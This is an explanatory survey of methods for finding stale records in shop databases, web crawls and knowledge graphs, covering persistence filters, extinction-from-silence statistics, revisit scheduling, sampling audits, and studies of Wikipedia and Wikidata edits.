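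Perpetua runs several persistence filters side by side, each with its own typical lifetime, and uses the one that best fits the observations. When the probability of presence drops below 0.05, it switches to a set of *emergence filters*, which do the same calculation with presence and absence swapped. These estimate when the thing will return, and Perpetua switches back when the probability of presence reaches 0.95.

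It learns the lifetimes from past data. It first uses its current parameters to estimate how long each past stay lasted and which pattern the stay belonged to. It then sets each pattern's hazard to the expected number of stays in that pattern divided by their expected total length, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

The main test on real data used 12,427 photographs of car parks at a Brazilian university, taken every five minutes over more than thirty days. An image-recognition program reported whether each space held a car and was right 80% to 86% of the time. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of occupied spaces correctly called occupied and the share of empty spaces correctly called empty. Random guessing would score 0.5. On one view of 28 spaces, Perpetua scored 0.823 and the original filter scored 0.512, each at the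 prediction interval where it did best.

However, an older variant of the filter that gives extra weight to the latest observation scored 0.813. On a second view, with 45 spaces, this variant scored 0.792 against Perpetua's 0.798 and had a smaller average error. So most of the gain in this test seems to come from recovering after an absence, which the older variant can also do. For predictions more than ten hours ahead on the second view, methods that learn daily and weekly cycles did better than any filter.

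*Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which addresses that weakness. It runs the persistence and emergence models together and weights each by how well it explains the observations, multiplied by a prior expectation for that time of day or week. The expectation can come from past cycles or, where there is no data, from a language model. The observations count for less as the most recent one ages, and after some hours the weights depend only on the expectation.

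In a simulated week that included an unexpected long weekend, the successor's average error was 0.042 with learned cycles and 0.044 with a language model's expectations, compared with 0.066 for Perpetua and 0.151 for the learned cycles alone. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also ran a robot for three weeks in a laboratory where people moved 21 objects among 28 places every two hours. The robot found objects more reliably than two existing systems did, but the people followed a prepared schedule, so there was a pattern to learn.

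These methods suit things that come and go many times. A parking space may empty and fill every day, which gives Perpetua dozens of stays to learn from, while a bakery usually closes once. The methods also count a space as occupied again when a different car arrives, because they track the space rather than the car. That is correct for a database of shopfronts, but in a database of businesses, the same calculation could mark the closed bakery as open when the café replaces it.

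### Estimating lifetimes from a picture

If a shop's own history is too short to learn from, its survival curve has to come from another source. *PreSIST* (Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas, 2026) gets survival curves from a vision-language model, an AI system that takes both images and text. The paper points out that an object's class is a poor guide to how long it will stay, since a car at a traffic light will leave within seconds while one in a parking space may stay for hours.

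PreSIST starts from one photograph with the object outlined. The model writes a description of the scene and the activity in it, and separately a description of the object and what it touches. A third query uses only the two descriptions. It asks for the time by which a quarter of comparable objects would have gone, *q*₂₅, and the time by which three-quarters would have, *q*₇₅. Two such times determine a Weibull curve:

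*k* = 1.57 / ln(*q*₇₅ / *q*₂₅)

For a shop, answers of 2.9 and 13.9 years would give a *k* of 1 and a timescale of ten years, which is the constant hazard used in the worked example. Answers of 1 and 20 years would give a *k* of about 0.5, meaning that many shops fail early and the rest last a long time. The curve then goes into an ordinary persistence filter, which can revise the result when someone checks the shop again.

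To test this, Adkins and colleagues labelled more than 250 object tracks, each recording when an object was last present and, where possible, first absent. The tracks come from four settings: Oxford streets filmed over a year, kitchens filmed over several days, and a university campus filmed both over several days and within single days. Each prediction used one image and no later observations, so the test evaluates only the survival curves. The table gives balanced accuracy.

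| Setting | PreSIST | One direct query to the model | Lookup by object class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford RobotCar | 0.904 | 0.861 | 0.656 |
| Campus, several days | 0.865 | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Kitchens | 0.834 | 0.827 | 0.711 |
| Campus, single day | 0.708 | 0.807 | 0.513 |

The class lookup's lifetimes also came from a language model, but the model was given only the name of the class, without the picture. Most of the improvement on the Oxford data came from showing the model the picture, and the three-step procedure added a smaller amount. In the single-day setting, with hour-long recordings of a lobby and some outdoor tables, the procedure did worse than one direct query. Adkins and colleagues suspect this was due to small differences over short periods.

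The queries took seven to nine seconds per object. Adkins and colleagues also trained a small vision-only program to imitate the answers, which took 0.04 seconds and scored 0.852 on the Oxford data. They tested both versions on images of a car park against methods trained on up to 35 days of data from the same place. Only one of those methods beat the full version, and two beat the small one. General knowledge about how long things last can therefore compete with weeks of local records. Nobody has yet shown this for shops, where the useful cue in a photograph might be a poster for a closing-down sale.

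*Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) gets its curves from data instead. For a new object, the program finds the thirty training objects that look most like it and estimates a hazard from how long those stayed put. It then adjusts that hazard as it observes the object, so a mug that never moves ends up with a lower hazard than other mugs.

In 120 simulated sequences of visits to rooms, the program gave a higher probability to an object that stayed than to one that left 91% of the time, compared with 79% for a filter that used one rate for all objects. A hand-written table of lifetimes, such as one day for bread and ten years for a sink, ranked objects fairly well but gave much worse probabilities than the single-rate filter. On scans of 47 real environments, the program again did better than the single-rate filter, although adjusting the rate for each object made no difference.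 In five rooms where someone had rearranged things at random, the single-rate filter gave better probabilities than the program.

Canh and colleagues also gave the filter the true hazard of every simulated object, but it ranked the objects hardly better than with estimated hazards, because which object leaves next is largely a matter of chance. Similarly, a perfect survival curve for bakeries would do little to identify which ones had closed, so finding them would still take evidence about each bakery.

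### Silence as evidence

Some of that evidence is indirect, such as customers no longer posting photographs and reviews of a shop. Biologists likewise have to infer extinction from a lack of sightings, since hardly anyone witnesses the death of the last member of a species. The statistician Andrew Solow proposed a simple test for extinction in 1993, which Smith and Solow (2012) explain in *Missing and presumed lost*.

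Suppose people have sighted a species *n* times in a record of length *T*, most recently at time *t*. If the species still exists and sightings happen at a steady rate, each of the *n* sightings is equally likely to fall anywhere in the record. The chance that one of them falls before *t* is *t* / *T*, so the chance that all of them do is

*p* = (*t* / *T*)^*n*

For ten sightings, the last of them in year 10 of a 15-year record, this probability is (10/15)^10, or 0.017, so a gap that long would be surprising if the species were still there. For only two sightings, as with a rarely reviewed locksmith, it is 0.44, and the same gap would be almost no evidence of a change.

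A sighting that begins the record doesn't count, because it is bound to fall at the start. People saw the Caribbean monk seal in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. Smith and Solow start the record in 1915 and end it in 2011. That leaves four sightings and gives a *p* of (37/96)^4, or 0.022, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for concluding that the seal is extinct.

A *p* of 0.022 does not mean that the seal has a 2.2% chance of being alive. It is the chance of so long a silence if the seal is alive. To get the probability that something still exists, one also needs a prior probability. McCrea, Cheale and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, review methods of both kinds, including Solow's own Bayesian version. That version multiplies the prior odds of survival by

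(*n* − 1) / [(*T* / *t*)^(*n* − 1) − 1]

Consider a bakery with ten reviews in ten months and none in the next five. The Bayes factor for its still being open is 0.24. With a closure hazard of 0.1 a year, the prior probability that it has lasted the fifteen months is 0.88, and the reviews reduce this to about 0.64. The bakery is therefore probably still open, even though the silence has a *p* of 0.017, because few shops close in fifteen months. The result also depends on the assumed review rate. If the bakery were known to average exactly one review a month while open, the probability would be about 0.44.

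Solow's basic test treats every sighting as genuine. If someone reposts an old photograph of the bakery in month 14 of 15, the test counts it as an eleventh sighting, and *p* rises from 0.017 to 0.47. Biologists have built models that separate certain from uncertain sightings, but these can disagree. McCrea and colleagues report that two plausible models led to different conclusions about the ivory-billed woodpecker, depending on whether the model assumed that certain and uncertain sightings came from the same process.

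### Silence and not looking

The test's weakest assumption is that the sighting rate stays steady. Smith and Solow describe this rate as roughly proportional to the number of animals multiplied by the search effort, so it can fall without an extinction if either the population or the search effort shrinks.

The animals may become scarcer. If the monk seal's sighting rate was already declining before 1952, *p* rises from 0.022 to 0.17, and almost sixty years without a sighting are no longer strong evidence of extinction. Smith and Solow add that the record shows no sign of such a decline, but five sightings would hardly be enough to reveal one. A failing shop also tends to lose customers before it closes, and one that has lost most of them leaves few records even while it is still trading.

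The test also fails completely if people stop looking, because *t* / *T* measures elapsed time rather than the amount of searching. Replacing it with the share of all searching done before the last sighting corrects this. In the example with ten sightings, suppose people searched only a fifth as hard after year 10. The last five years then count as one, the share is 10/11, and *p* is 0.39 instead of 0.017. If nobody searched after year 10, the share and *p* are both 1, and the lack of sightings provides no information, however long it lasts. McCrea and colleagues describe several published methods that allow for changing effort, beginning with one by McCarthy.

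For shops, the hard part is measuring observation effort. If an app loses half its users, reviews will drop everywhere. Comparing a shop with its neighbours can help show whether this has happened. If reviews have dropped along the whole street, the reviewers have probably left, but if only the bakery's reviews have dropped, the bakery has more likely closed.

The persistence filter also needs to distinguish a miss from no observation. A miss means that someone looked for the shop and did not find it. If nobody looked, the probability should fall only as fast as the survival curve. In the worked example, entering a miss gives 0.53 and entering nothing gives 0.82. A database that stores "no check-ins this month" as a miss for every shop will steadily lower the probability that unvisited shops are still open. Canh and colleagues avoid this by giving each object one of three results per visit: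 found, missed, or out of view. Their program uses the camera's position to work out whether it could have seen the spot. In their scans of real rooms, a removed object was absent on 46 occasions, and the later scan covered its former location on only 7 of them.

The bakery's record contains one sighting, the surveyor's visit in March 2025. That visit also starts the record, so Solow's test has no sightings to use, and *p* is 1. Nobody has checked the bakery since, so the persistence filter has no misses to use either. In March 2026, six months after the baker shut the shop, the filter's probability that the bakery is open is still exp(−0.1), or 0.90.

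## Choosing which records to check again

A 0.90 probability that the bakery is open does not settle whether the map company should send someone to look. That also depends on what the visit costs and how much harm a wrong record would do before the next chance to check. A visit is worth making when

probability that the record is stale × harm if it is stale > cost of the visit

Suppose a bakery and a late-night pharmacy both have a closure hazard of 0.1 a year, and someone last saw each open a year ago. Each record is stale with probability 0.095, and a visit to check it costs £10. A wrong record costs the bakery's customers £50 in wasted journeys, but it costs the pharmacy's customers £500 because some go without medicine.

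| | Bakery | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm after one year | £4.76 | £47.58 |
| Probability at which a visit pays | 20% | 2% |
| Time until the record reaches it | 2.2 years | 74 days |

The company should visit the pharmacy and leave the bakery for another year. But if the shops are on the same street, checking the bakery on the way might cost only £1, which would make it worth checking too.

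The rule assumes that a visit always reveals the true status. If visitors mistake a closed bakery for an open one 20% of the time, visits prevent only 80% of the harm, and the threshold rises from 20% to 25%.

### Keeping copies of web pages fresh

Search engines face the same choice on a much larger scale. They store copies of web pages and usually have to fetch a page again to detect whether it has changed. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999) worked out when to fetch each page. They define *freshness* as the share of copies that match the current pages, and assume that each page changes at random times with a constant average rate *r*.

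At time *t* after a visit, the copy still matches with probability exp(−*rt*), the same curve as for a shop with a constant hazard. Averaging this over the interval *I* between visits gives

average freshness = (1 − exp(−*rI*)) / (*rI*)

If records change at a rate of 0.1 a year, freshness is 0.95 with yearly checks and 0.79 with checks every five years. If the checks come at random times instead, still five years apart on average, freshness falls from 0.79 to 0.67.

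Cho and Garcia-Molina use *age* to measure how long a copy has been wrong, which freshness does not reflect. Age is zero for a current copy and otherwise the time since the page first differed from it. At the same rate of change, average age is 6 days with yearly checks and about 4.4 months with checks every five years. Checking every five years instead of yearly makes stale copies about four times as common but multiplies the average age by 23.

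A crawler (the program that fetches the pages) rarely has a current copy of every page at once. *The Careless Coupon Collector's Problem* (2026) analyses a crawler that refreshes one page at a time while the others go stale independently. Unless pages change very rarely, the fraction of fresh pages settles below 100%.

### Why the fastest changers can deserve fewer visits

Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that, when the total number of visits is fixed, visiting pages in proportion to how often they change never does better on either measure than visiting every page equally often.

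A crawler that can make only one visit a day may do better to visit a page that changes once a day than one that changes nine times. At midday there is an even chance that the slower page has already changed. If it has, a visit keeps the copy correct for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day with a correct copy. If the faster page changes once in each ninth of a day, a visit midway through one of those periods has an expected gain of only 1/36 of a day, because the page soon changes again.

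Their larger example has five pages and five visits a day.

| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily visits for the highest freshness | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Daily visits for the lowest age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

The crawler should stop visiting the page that changes fastest if the goal is to maximise freshness, but should visit it slightly more often than any other page if the goal is to minimise age. This is because an abandoned page can reduce freshness by at most one page's worth, while its age grows without limit.

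In this example, the best schedule for freshness scores 0.374, slightly higher than the 0.365 from equal visits. Proportional visits score 0.317. Cho and Garcia-Molina found a larger gap when they applied their formulas to change rates from about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites, which they had fetched daily for four months. For a collection refreshed once a month on average, they predicted a freshness of 0.12 with proportional visits, 0.57 with equal visits and 0.62 with the best schedule. They calculated these figures from the model and did not measure them on a working crawler.

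In most shop databases, however, shops change slowly compared with any reasonable schedule of visits, so freshness is close to 1 − *rI*/2. The best number of visits is then proportional to the square root of the product of the change rate and the harm of an error. All else equal, a kind of shop that closes four times as often should get twice as many visits. The pharmacy should get about three times as many as the bakery.

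The argument for not rechecking records that change often also depends on those records changing again after they are corrected. A visitor who finds the bakery closed corrects its record for good, so a high closure rate is no reason to skip the check. Frequent change could be a reason if the record describes the shopfront and a new tenant arrives every few months.

### Noisy hints of change

Many websites publish a sitemap, a file that lists their pages and often the date each one last changed. In principle, a crawler could wait for a new date before checking a page again. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) checked sitemap signals for pages that earlier researchers had treated as having perfect ones. Fewer than one in five signals came with a real change, and fewer than half of the changes came with a signal.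 This is partly because websites and search engines disagree about what counts as a change, for example whether a corrected typo or a new advertisement does.

Their method combines the hints with elapsed time:

probability that the copy is current = exp(−*ut*) × *q*^*n*

Here *u* is the rate of changes that produce no hint, *t* is the time since the last visit, *q* is the share of hints that are false, and *n* is the number of hints since that visit.

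Suppose that a directory sends the map company removal notices, that half of all closures produce one, and that one notice in five is right. With a closure hazard of 0.1, *u* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.8. A year after a visit, the probability that a shop is open is 0.95 if it has no notice and 0.76 if it has one. One notice therefore lowers that probability as much as four and a half more years without a visit. But using the notices also makes the company more confident that a shop is open when it has closed without one. For the empty bakery, the company's estimate would be 0.95 instead of 0.90.

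To choose the next page, the crawler gives each one a score and visits the highest. Without hints, the score is

(importance / *r*) × [1 − (1 + *rt*) exp(−*rt*)]

where importance is the page's share of users' requests. The part in square brackets starts at 0 and approaches 1, so the score can never exceed importance divided by change rate. A page that changes fast enough therefore never reaches the top, which is how the crawler comes to abandon it.

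Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the method in simulations. When many hints were false, a crawler that treated every hint as true performed worse as the number of pages grew, because it kept returning to pages with frequent false alarms. In simulations with change rates from real pages, a simpler policy came close to the best result by treating every hint from good sources as true and ignoring the other sources. Its performance fell more than the full method's when the estimates of each source's quality were wrong.

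A web page can change even when the fact it states has not. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates a half-life for the web pages that answer each class of question, by refetching them over a week and comparing their main text. Even the pages for questions labelled "timeless" had a half-life of 22 days.

### Following an encyclopedia

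Liang, Zhang and Xiao (2017), in *How to Keep a Knowledge Base Synchronized with Its Encyclopedia Source*, scheduled visits for a Chinese knowledge base built from the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. They limited the program to 1,000 page visits a day so that the website would not block it, and ranked entities by

predicted updates per week × weeks since the last visit

The program starts with names in the day's news and popular searches, then follows links from their encyclopedia pages. In a trial with 86 such names, editors had updated the pages of more than half within a month, compared with three of 86 entities chosen at random. Of the 687 entities linked from the popular ones, 269 (39%) had recent updates.

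Liang and colleagues trained a model to rank the linked entities using each page's history, length, number of views and links. Of the twenty entities the model ranked highest, 95% received an update in the following month, compared with 85% when ranking by past update frequency alone and 40% in a random order. In use, there was a newer version of the page on 46 of the first 50 visits, and on 687 of all 1,000.

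Those figures measure precision, and Liang and colleagues did not report how many updated pages the program missed. A newer version of a page may contain only a correction or a late addition. The program also depends on an encyclopedia editor noticing the change. The bakery is not in the news, no popular page links to it, and nobody has edited its entry, so it would stay at the bottom of the queue.

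Chayka, Palpanas and Bouquet (2012), in *Defining and Measuring Data-Driven Quality Dimension of Staleness*, use the same kind of prediction in the opposite way, treating an entry as stale if an update was due and has not arrived. They measure its staleness by the time since the predicted date. One of their examples is a Wikipedia list that people edited almost daily until March 2009 and then left alone for two years, because editors had turned the page into a redirect to another article.

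### Changes that come together

The crawling models assume that pages change independently and at constant rates. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted exponential curve. But they pooled the gaps from many pages, which can hide irregular changes in individual pages. Liang and colleagues tested 94,873 encyclopedia entries separately, and fewer than 8% had monthly update counts that fitted the model. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites another reason for doubt, Brewington and Cybenko's finding that people modify most web pages during American working hours.

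For someone who checks shops once a year, changes that share a cause matter much more than uneven timing within a week, which makes little difference at that interval. *Cost-Effective Quality Evaluation for Evolving Knowledge Graphs* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a company takeover, which can change the records of subsidiaries, executives and stock identifiers at once.

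Suppose the bakery belongs to a chain of twenty. Each branch has a 2.5% chance of having closed for its own reasons, and there is a 2.5% chance that the whole chain has failed, so any given branch has a 4.9% chance of being closed. If a visitor finds one closed, the probability for each of the others rises to 52%. Under a schedule that assumes independence, the estimate for the others would stay at 4.9%, and they might go unchecked for years. Average freshness under a fixed schedule is the same whether or not closures are independent, so it would not reveal the problem.

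### Estimating the rates

Nobody knows the change rates in advance, and each visit shows only whether a page has changed since the last one, not how many times. Dividing the number of changes found by the time elapsed therefore gives too low a rate, as *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) points out. If a shopfront changes tenant at a rate of 0.5 a year and someone visits every two years, 63% of visits find a new tenant, which suggests a rate of 0.32. With regular visits, the correct calculation is

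rate = −ln(share of visits that find no change) / interval

This gives −ln(0.37)/2, or 0.5.

The correction fails if visits become too rare. Upadhyay, Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved in *Learning to Crawl* (2019) that if the gaps between visits to a page lengthen too quickly, every estimate of how often it changes has an error that further visits never remove. Eventually the page has changed by every visit, which is about equally consistent with any high rate of change.

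If a crawler that maximises freshness overestimates how often a page changes, it may stop visiting the page and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend visiting all the pages for an initial period to learn their rates of change before fixing the schedule, which works if the rates stay the same afterwards.

### What happens when people check only the likely changers

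Selective checking also distorts estimates for a whole database. Suppose a program flags 1,000 of 10,000 shops as likely to have closed, and the company visits only those. Of the flagged shops, 300 have closed, as have 270 of the other 9,000. The company finds that 30% of the shops it visits have closed, but the true share for the whole database is 5.7%.

Suppose a company lists 300 shops, visits the 30 that a model rates most likely to have closed, and finds that 9 have. If the company assumes the visited shops are typical, it will estimate that 30% of all the shops have closed. If it assumes the other 270 are still open, it will estimate 3%. The second mistake is easier to make, because an unvisited shop's record looks the same as the record of a shop someone has confirmed is open. A model trained on those records next year would learn that shops like the 270 never close, and the company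 would send even fewer people to check them.

As with missing labels, random visits to unflagged shops correct the error. Visiting 300 of the 9,000 would find about 9 closures. Each visited shop represents 30 shops, so the estimate is 270 closures in the unflagged group, which gives the correct total of 570. With so few closures found, chance has a large effect, and the 95% range for the unflagged group is roughly 100 to 440. The visits also look wasteful because 97% of them find no closure.

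### Auditing a knowledge graph by sampling

*Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how to estimate a knowledge graph's accuracy from a small random sample. People label a batch of facts as correct or incorrect, calculate the share that are correct and its margin of error, and label more batches until the margin is small enough. If about 5% of facts are wrong, estimating that share to within two percentage points takes roughly 460 labels, whether the graph holds a million facts or a billion.

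Annotators spend much of their effort identifying the entity a record describes. To check where Michael Jordan was born, an annotator must first work out whether the record refers to the basketball player or the computer scientist, but can then quickly check several more facts about the same person. Sampling entities and checking a few facts about each reduced the cost of an audit by up to 60%.

The usual margin of error can mislead when nearly all the facts are correct. If the first 30 facts checked are all correct, the simplest formula gives a margin of zero, and the audit could stop with an estimate of 100%. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) uses Bayesian intervals instead. If every possible accuracy is treated as equally likely beforehand, 30 correct facts out of 30 would give a 95% interval from about 91% to 100%. The paper's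 method needed up to 47% fewer labels than earlier ones when the audit had to be very precise.

Language models can also sort facts into groups for people to sample, without deciding which facts are true. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, by Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, uses the models' predictions to form the groups and estimates accuracy from the samples. As long as people check a random sample from every group, poor predictions make the audit less efficient but do not bias it.

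An audit estimates how many records are wrong but identifies only the wrong ones in its sample. If 5,000 of 100,000 records are stale, a sample of 460 would find about 23 of them and leave the other 4,977 unidentified. An audit can therefore show that a programme of checks is missing stale records, but it is a very slow way to find a particular one.

Audits can also miss stale facts. Gao and colleagues extend their method to growing graphs and reuse labels from earlier audits, which reduces the annotation work by up to 80%. They consider only the addition of new facts, so a fact labelled correct last year still counts as correct, even if the world has changed since. If an annotator confirmed in March 2025 that the bakery was open, the 2026 audit would reuse that answer. Checking the old sample again would take more work, but it would show what share of those facts had changed in a year, which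 is the unbiased rate needed to schedule visits.

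## What the edit histories of Wikipedia and Wikidata show

Wikipedia and Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers and bots edit, both keep their old versions, which makes it easy to test methods for finding stale records. A researcher can take a copy from 2017, have a program predict which of its facts have changed since, and check the predictions against a copy from 2020. The test can cover thousands of entities because no one has to visit or call each one.

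*WHAD* (Alfonseca, Garrido and colleagues, 2013) is a dataset of edits to English Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of facts beside the articles. It stores the property, old value, new value and time of every edit. By March 2012 it held 510 million entries from about 2 million articles.

The stored time is when someone edited the infobox, which may be long after the event. Many edits don't correspond to any event. Between 2006 and 2010, editors changed the entry for the president in the article on France 116 times, although the country changed president only once, in May 2007. Some of these edits added details such as the president's party. Others came from a dispute about whether to enter Nicolas Sarkozy when he won the election or when he took office. In July 2009, one vandal repeatedly entered Philippe Pétain. After Alfonseca and colleagues removed implausibly long values and edits reversed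 within a minute, 39 million of the 510 million entries remained.

### How many edits record a real change

People and bots made 20 million edits to Wikidata in February 2021. To find out what such edits consist of, Shrinivasan and Razniewski first looked at Cristiano Ronaldo's entry, which had 27 changes in 2018. Only two recorded something that had just happened, such as his move to Juventus. Ten filled in older facts, such as his father's name, and fifteen were corrections, such as a height of 185.4 cm instead of 185.

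They then took the entries of 2,533 Premier League footballers, which changed 4,429 times in 2020, and checked 50 changes to each of four properties by hand.

| Property | Real change | Late completion | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Award won | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| Participated in | 2% | 67% | 31% |
| Country for sport | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| All four | 9% | 62% | 29% |

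The 9% is not an estimate for Wikidata as a whole, because all the entries were for footballers and each property contributed 50 edits, however often people edited it. It also rests on fewer than twenty real changes. Even for a footballer's team, which changes often, five edits in six had a cause other than a real change.

Deletions are also hard to interpret. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared 311 weekly copies of the database and found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and not restored. A removed statement may have been false or out of date, but an editor may also have moved it to a more suitable property or changed its punctuation, as when "Pamela C Rasmussen" became "Pamela C. Rasmussen".

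Editors can also keep a statement and mark it as deprecated, which they had done to 10 million statements by January 2021. The mark can mean either that a newer statement has replaced the old one or that the old one was always wrong, so it does not separate outdated statements from mistakes. Wikidata's statement that Pluto is a planet is deprecated, with an end date of 13 September 2006, although Pluto itself stayed the same and astronomers changed the definition of a planet.

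### Three rules for recognising a real change

Shrinivasan and Razniewski first exclude edits that replace or remove an existing value, treating them as corrections. This works for a footballer's team because Wikidata keeps the former clubs when the new one is added. In a shop database where "closed" overwrites "open", the same step would discard the closures.

They tried three rules for separating real changes from late completions. The *timestamp rule* counts an addition as a real change if the new value has a date within the period, such as "Juventus, 2018". The second rule treats any list with at least one value as already complete, so it counts any new value as a real change. The *bulk rule* treats several values added on the same day as a late completion. For example, if an entry gains four siblings in one day, someone has probably added missing relatives, since few people gain four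 siblings in a year.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| List was already complete | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Bulk | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The second rule found most real changes but also flagged many late completions, because the lists were often incomplete. The bulk rule's precision was 8%, no better than choosing edits at random, since 9% of the edits in the sample were real changes. Shrinivasan and Razniewski suggest that a real event may prompt someone to make several edits at once.

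The timestamp rule made no errors on 50 edits to teams, but only eight or nine of those edits reflected real changes. The rule also depends on editors entering dates. In the sample, 99% of footballers had at least one dated team, but only 3.9% had a date for the number of matches played, the property with the next most dates. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found that the missing dates mattered less than they had expected, because the undated properties they checked had hardly changed in the real world.

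### Which facts can change at all

A search for changes can skip facts that rarely or never change, such as a person's birthplace or most properties of a dead person. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found that an end date, such as a death or a company's dissolution, was a useful sign that an entry would stay the same. Inactivity in the Wikipedia article was almost useless as a sign, so a lack of edits is not evidence that nothing has happened.

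One study of Wikidata classed a property as changeable if it had changed at least once for 5% of the entities of a given kind, such as footballers or companies. It counted past changes in different ways and compared the results with the researchers' own judgement of which properties can change. Counting past edits gave an F1 of 0 for footballers and 0.34 for companies, while counting the values listed in the current version gave 0.88 and 0.90. The current version was a better guide than the edit history because former clubs stay on the list, while most edits are corrections and late additions.

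Dated values can also supply the survival curves that a persistence filter needs. Shrinivasan and Razniewski plotted the gaps between 20,756 changes of team by 5,000 footballers. Ronaldo, for example, joined new clubs in 2002, 2003, 2009 and 2018, which gives gaps of one, six and nine years. They point out that the gaps are not independent, since young players often move every year and older ones every three or four years. The method also leaves out each player's current stay. A player who has spent twelve years at his only club contributes no gap, so a curve drawn from the gaps alone would make stays look too short.

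### Predicting which footballers changed teams

For the main test, Shrinivasan and Razniewski trained a separate model for each property to predict whether it had changed between 2017 and 2020. Each model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted clues to produce a probability. They used the timestamp rule to label entities as changed or unchanged, and half the entities in each test set had changed.

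The best model for detecting that a footballer had changed teams used the words in the player's Wikipedia article and reached an F1 of 0.83. Words such as "contract" and "sign" raised the predicted chance of a move, while "manager" and "coach" lowered it, presumably because they appear in articles about retired players. The model used the latest version of each article, so when a player had moved, it was often detecting a transfer that a Wikipedia editor had already reported. It also gave weight to "2018" and "2019", which would help little in finding a transfer in 2026.

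A model given only the player's age scored 0.75, mainly by predicting that players under 30 would move. Most of the result therefore required no information about the player's recent career. Age was almost useless for predicting changes in politicians' positions, scoring 0.53, compared with 0.73 for the article text. Another model used whether similar entities had changed in the same period, and scored 0.74 for footballers and 0.68 for politicians. The hardest property to predict was a football club's head coach, for which the best model scored 0.64.

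Shrinivasan and Razniewski also tried the football task by hand on 50 players, half of whom had moved, and scored about 0.80. With so few cases, the difference from the model's 0.83 could easily be chance. A sentence reporting a transfer usually gave them the answer. If a long article mentioned no transfer, they assumed the player had stayed, and if the article was short, they used the player's age and the date of the last move, which they describe as closer to guessing. Their answers, like the model's, were marked against the timestamp rule, so a correct answer about a transfer missing from Wikidata would have counted as wrong.

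### The football result at a realistic base rate

Shrinivasan and Razniewski do not give figures for other base rates, but one can calculate them from precision and recall. At the 5% base rate used earlier, the football model's precision falls from 0.81 to about 0.18, and its F1 from 0.83 to 0.30. The figures for the other properties are lower still.

| Property | Published precision | Published recall | Unchanged records flagged (calculated) | Precision at 5% (calculated) |
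|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footballers' teams | 0.81 | 0.85 | 20% | 0.18 |
| Politicians' positions | 0.75 | 0.72 | 24% | 0.14 |
| Actors' awards | 0.70 | 0.73 | 31% | 0.11 |
| Clubs' head coaches | 0.61 | 0.68 | 43% | 0.08 |

Far more than 5% of active footballers change teams over three years. But if players move every three years on average, about 5% will have moved after two months, so 5% is roughly the base rate for someone who rechecks the records every two months. The model's error rates might also differ over so short a period.

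A high base rate can make a weak model look good. If four clubs in five replaced their head coach within three years, the coach model's precision would be 86%, but flagging every club would give 80%.

### Edits that usually come together

Another way to find stale records is to learn which edits usually occur together and look for incomplete sets. When the footballer Neymar moved from Barcelona to Paris Saint-Germain in 2017, editors had to update the Wikipedia pages for him and both clubs. *Fixing Wikipedia Interlinks Using Revision History Patterns* (Milo, Novgorodov and Razmadze, 2021) describes a typical mistake, in which someone updates the new club's page but forgets the old club's, which still lists the player.

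A fixed rule that a club's page must link back to any player's page that links to it would treat a mismatch an hour after a transfer the same as one a year later. Different people edit the pages, and rumours lead them to add and remove links before the move is official. In the log that Milo and colleagues print, the links between Neymar and the two clubs changed ten times, and six of those edits cancelled each other out.

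Their program, WiClean, therefore learns both the set of edits and how long editors usually take to complete it. It divides the history into time windows and replaces names with types, so that Neymar's move becomes "a player's page drops one club and adds another, the old club's page drops the player, and the new club's page adds the player". The edits can occur in any order. The frequency of a pattern is the share of players who take part in it within a window. If a frequent pattern is still incomplete when its window closes, the program alerts an editor and suggests the missing edits.

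One set of edits in the same log looks incomplete. Editors removed Juventus from Gianluigi Buffon's page and updated the squad lists of Juventus and Paris Saint-Germain, but the log has no entry adding Paris Saint-Germain to Buffon's page.

In tests on real Wikipedia data, WiClean found actual errors in several kinds of article. It depends on most editors making all the related edits. If they usually forgot to update the old club's page, that edit would be too rare to enter the pattern, and the program would not flag it as missing.

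In *Detecting Stale Data in Wikipedia Infoboxes*, Barth, Bleidt and colleagues (2023) looked for expected changes across all of English Wikipedia. The work came from a group at the Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI) in Potsdam that studies how data changes. Using every infobox change over 15 years, they combined a method based on correlations between changes with a rule-based one, and trained them on different timescales.

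The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, had suggested a precision of at least 85%. Over a whole year the system reached 89.69% precision and predicted 8.19% of all changes, which would let Wikipedia mark an average of 3,362 fields a week as potentially stale. Missing most changes in order to make few false predictions is sensible for a warning shown to readers, because they would soon ignore one that was often wrong.

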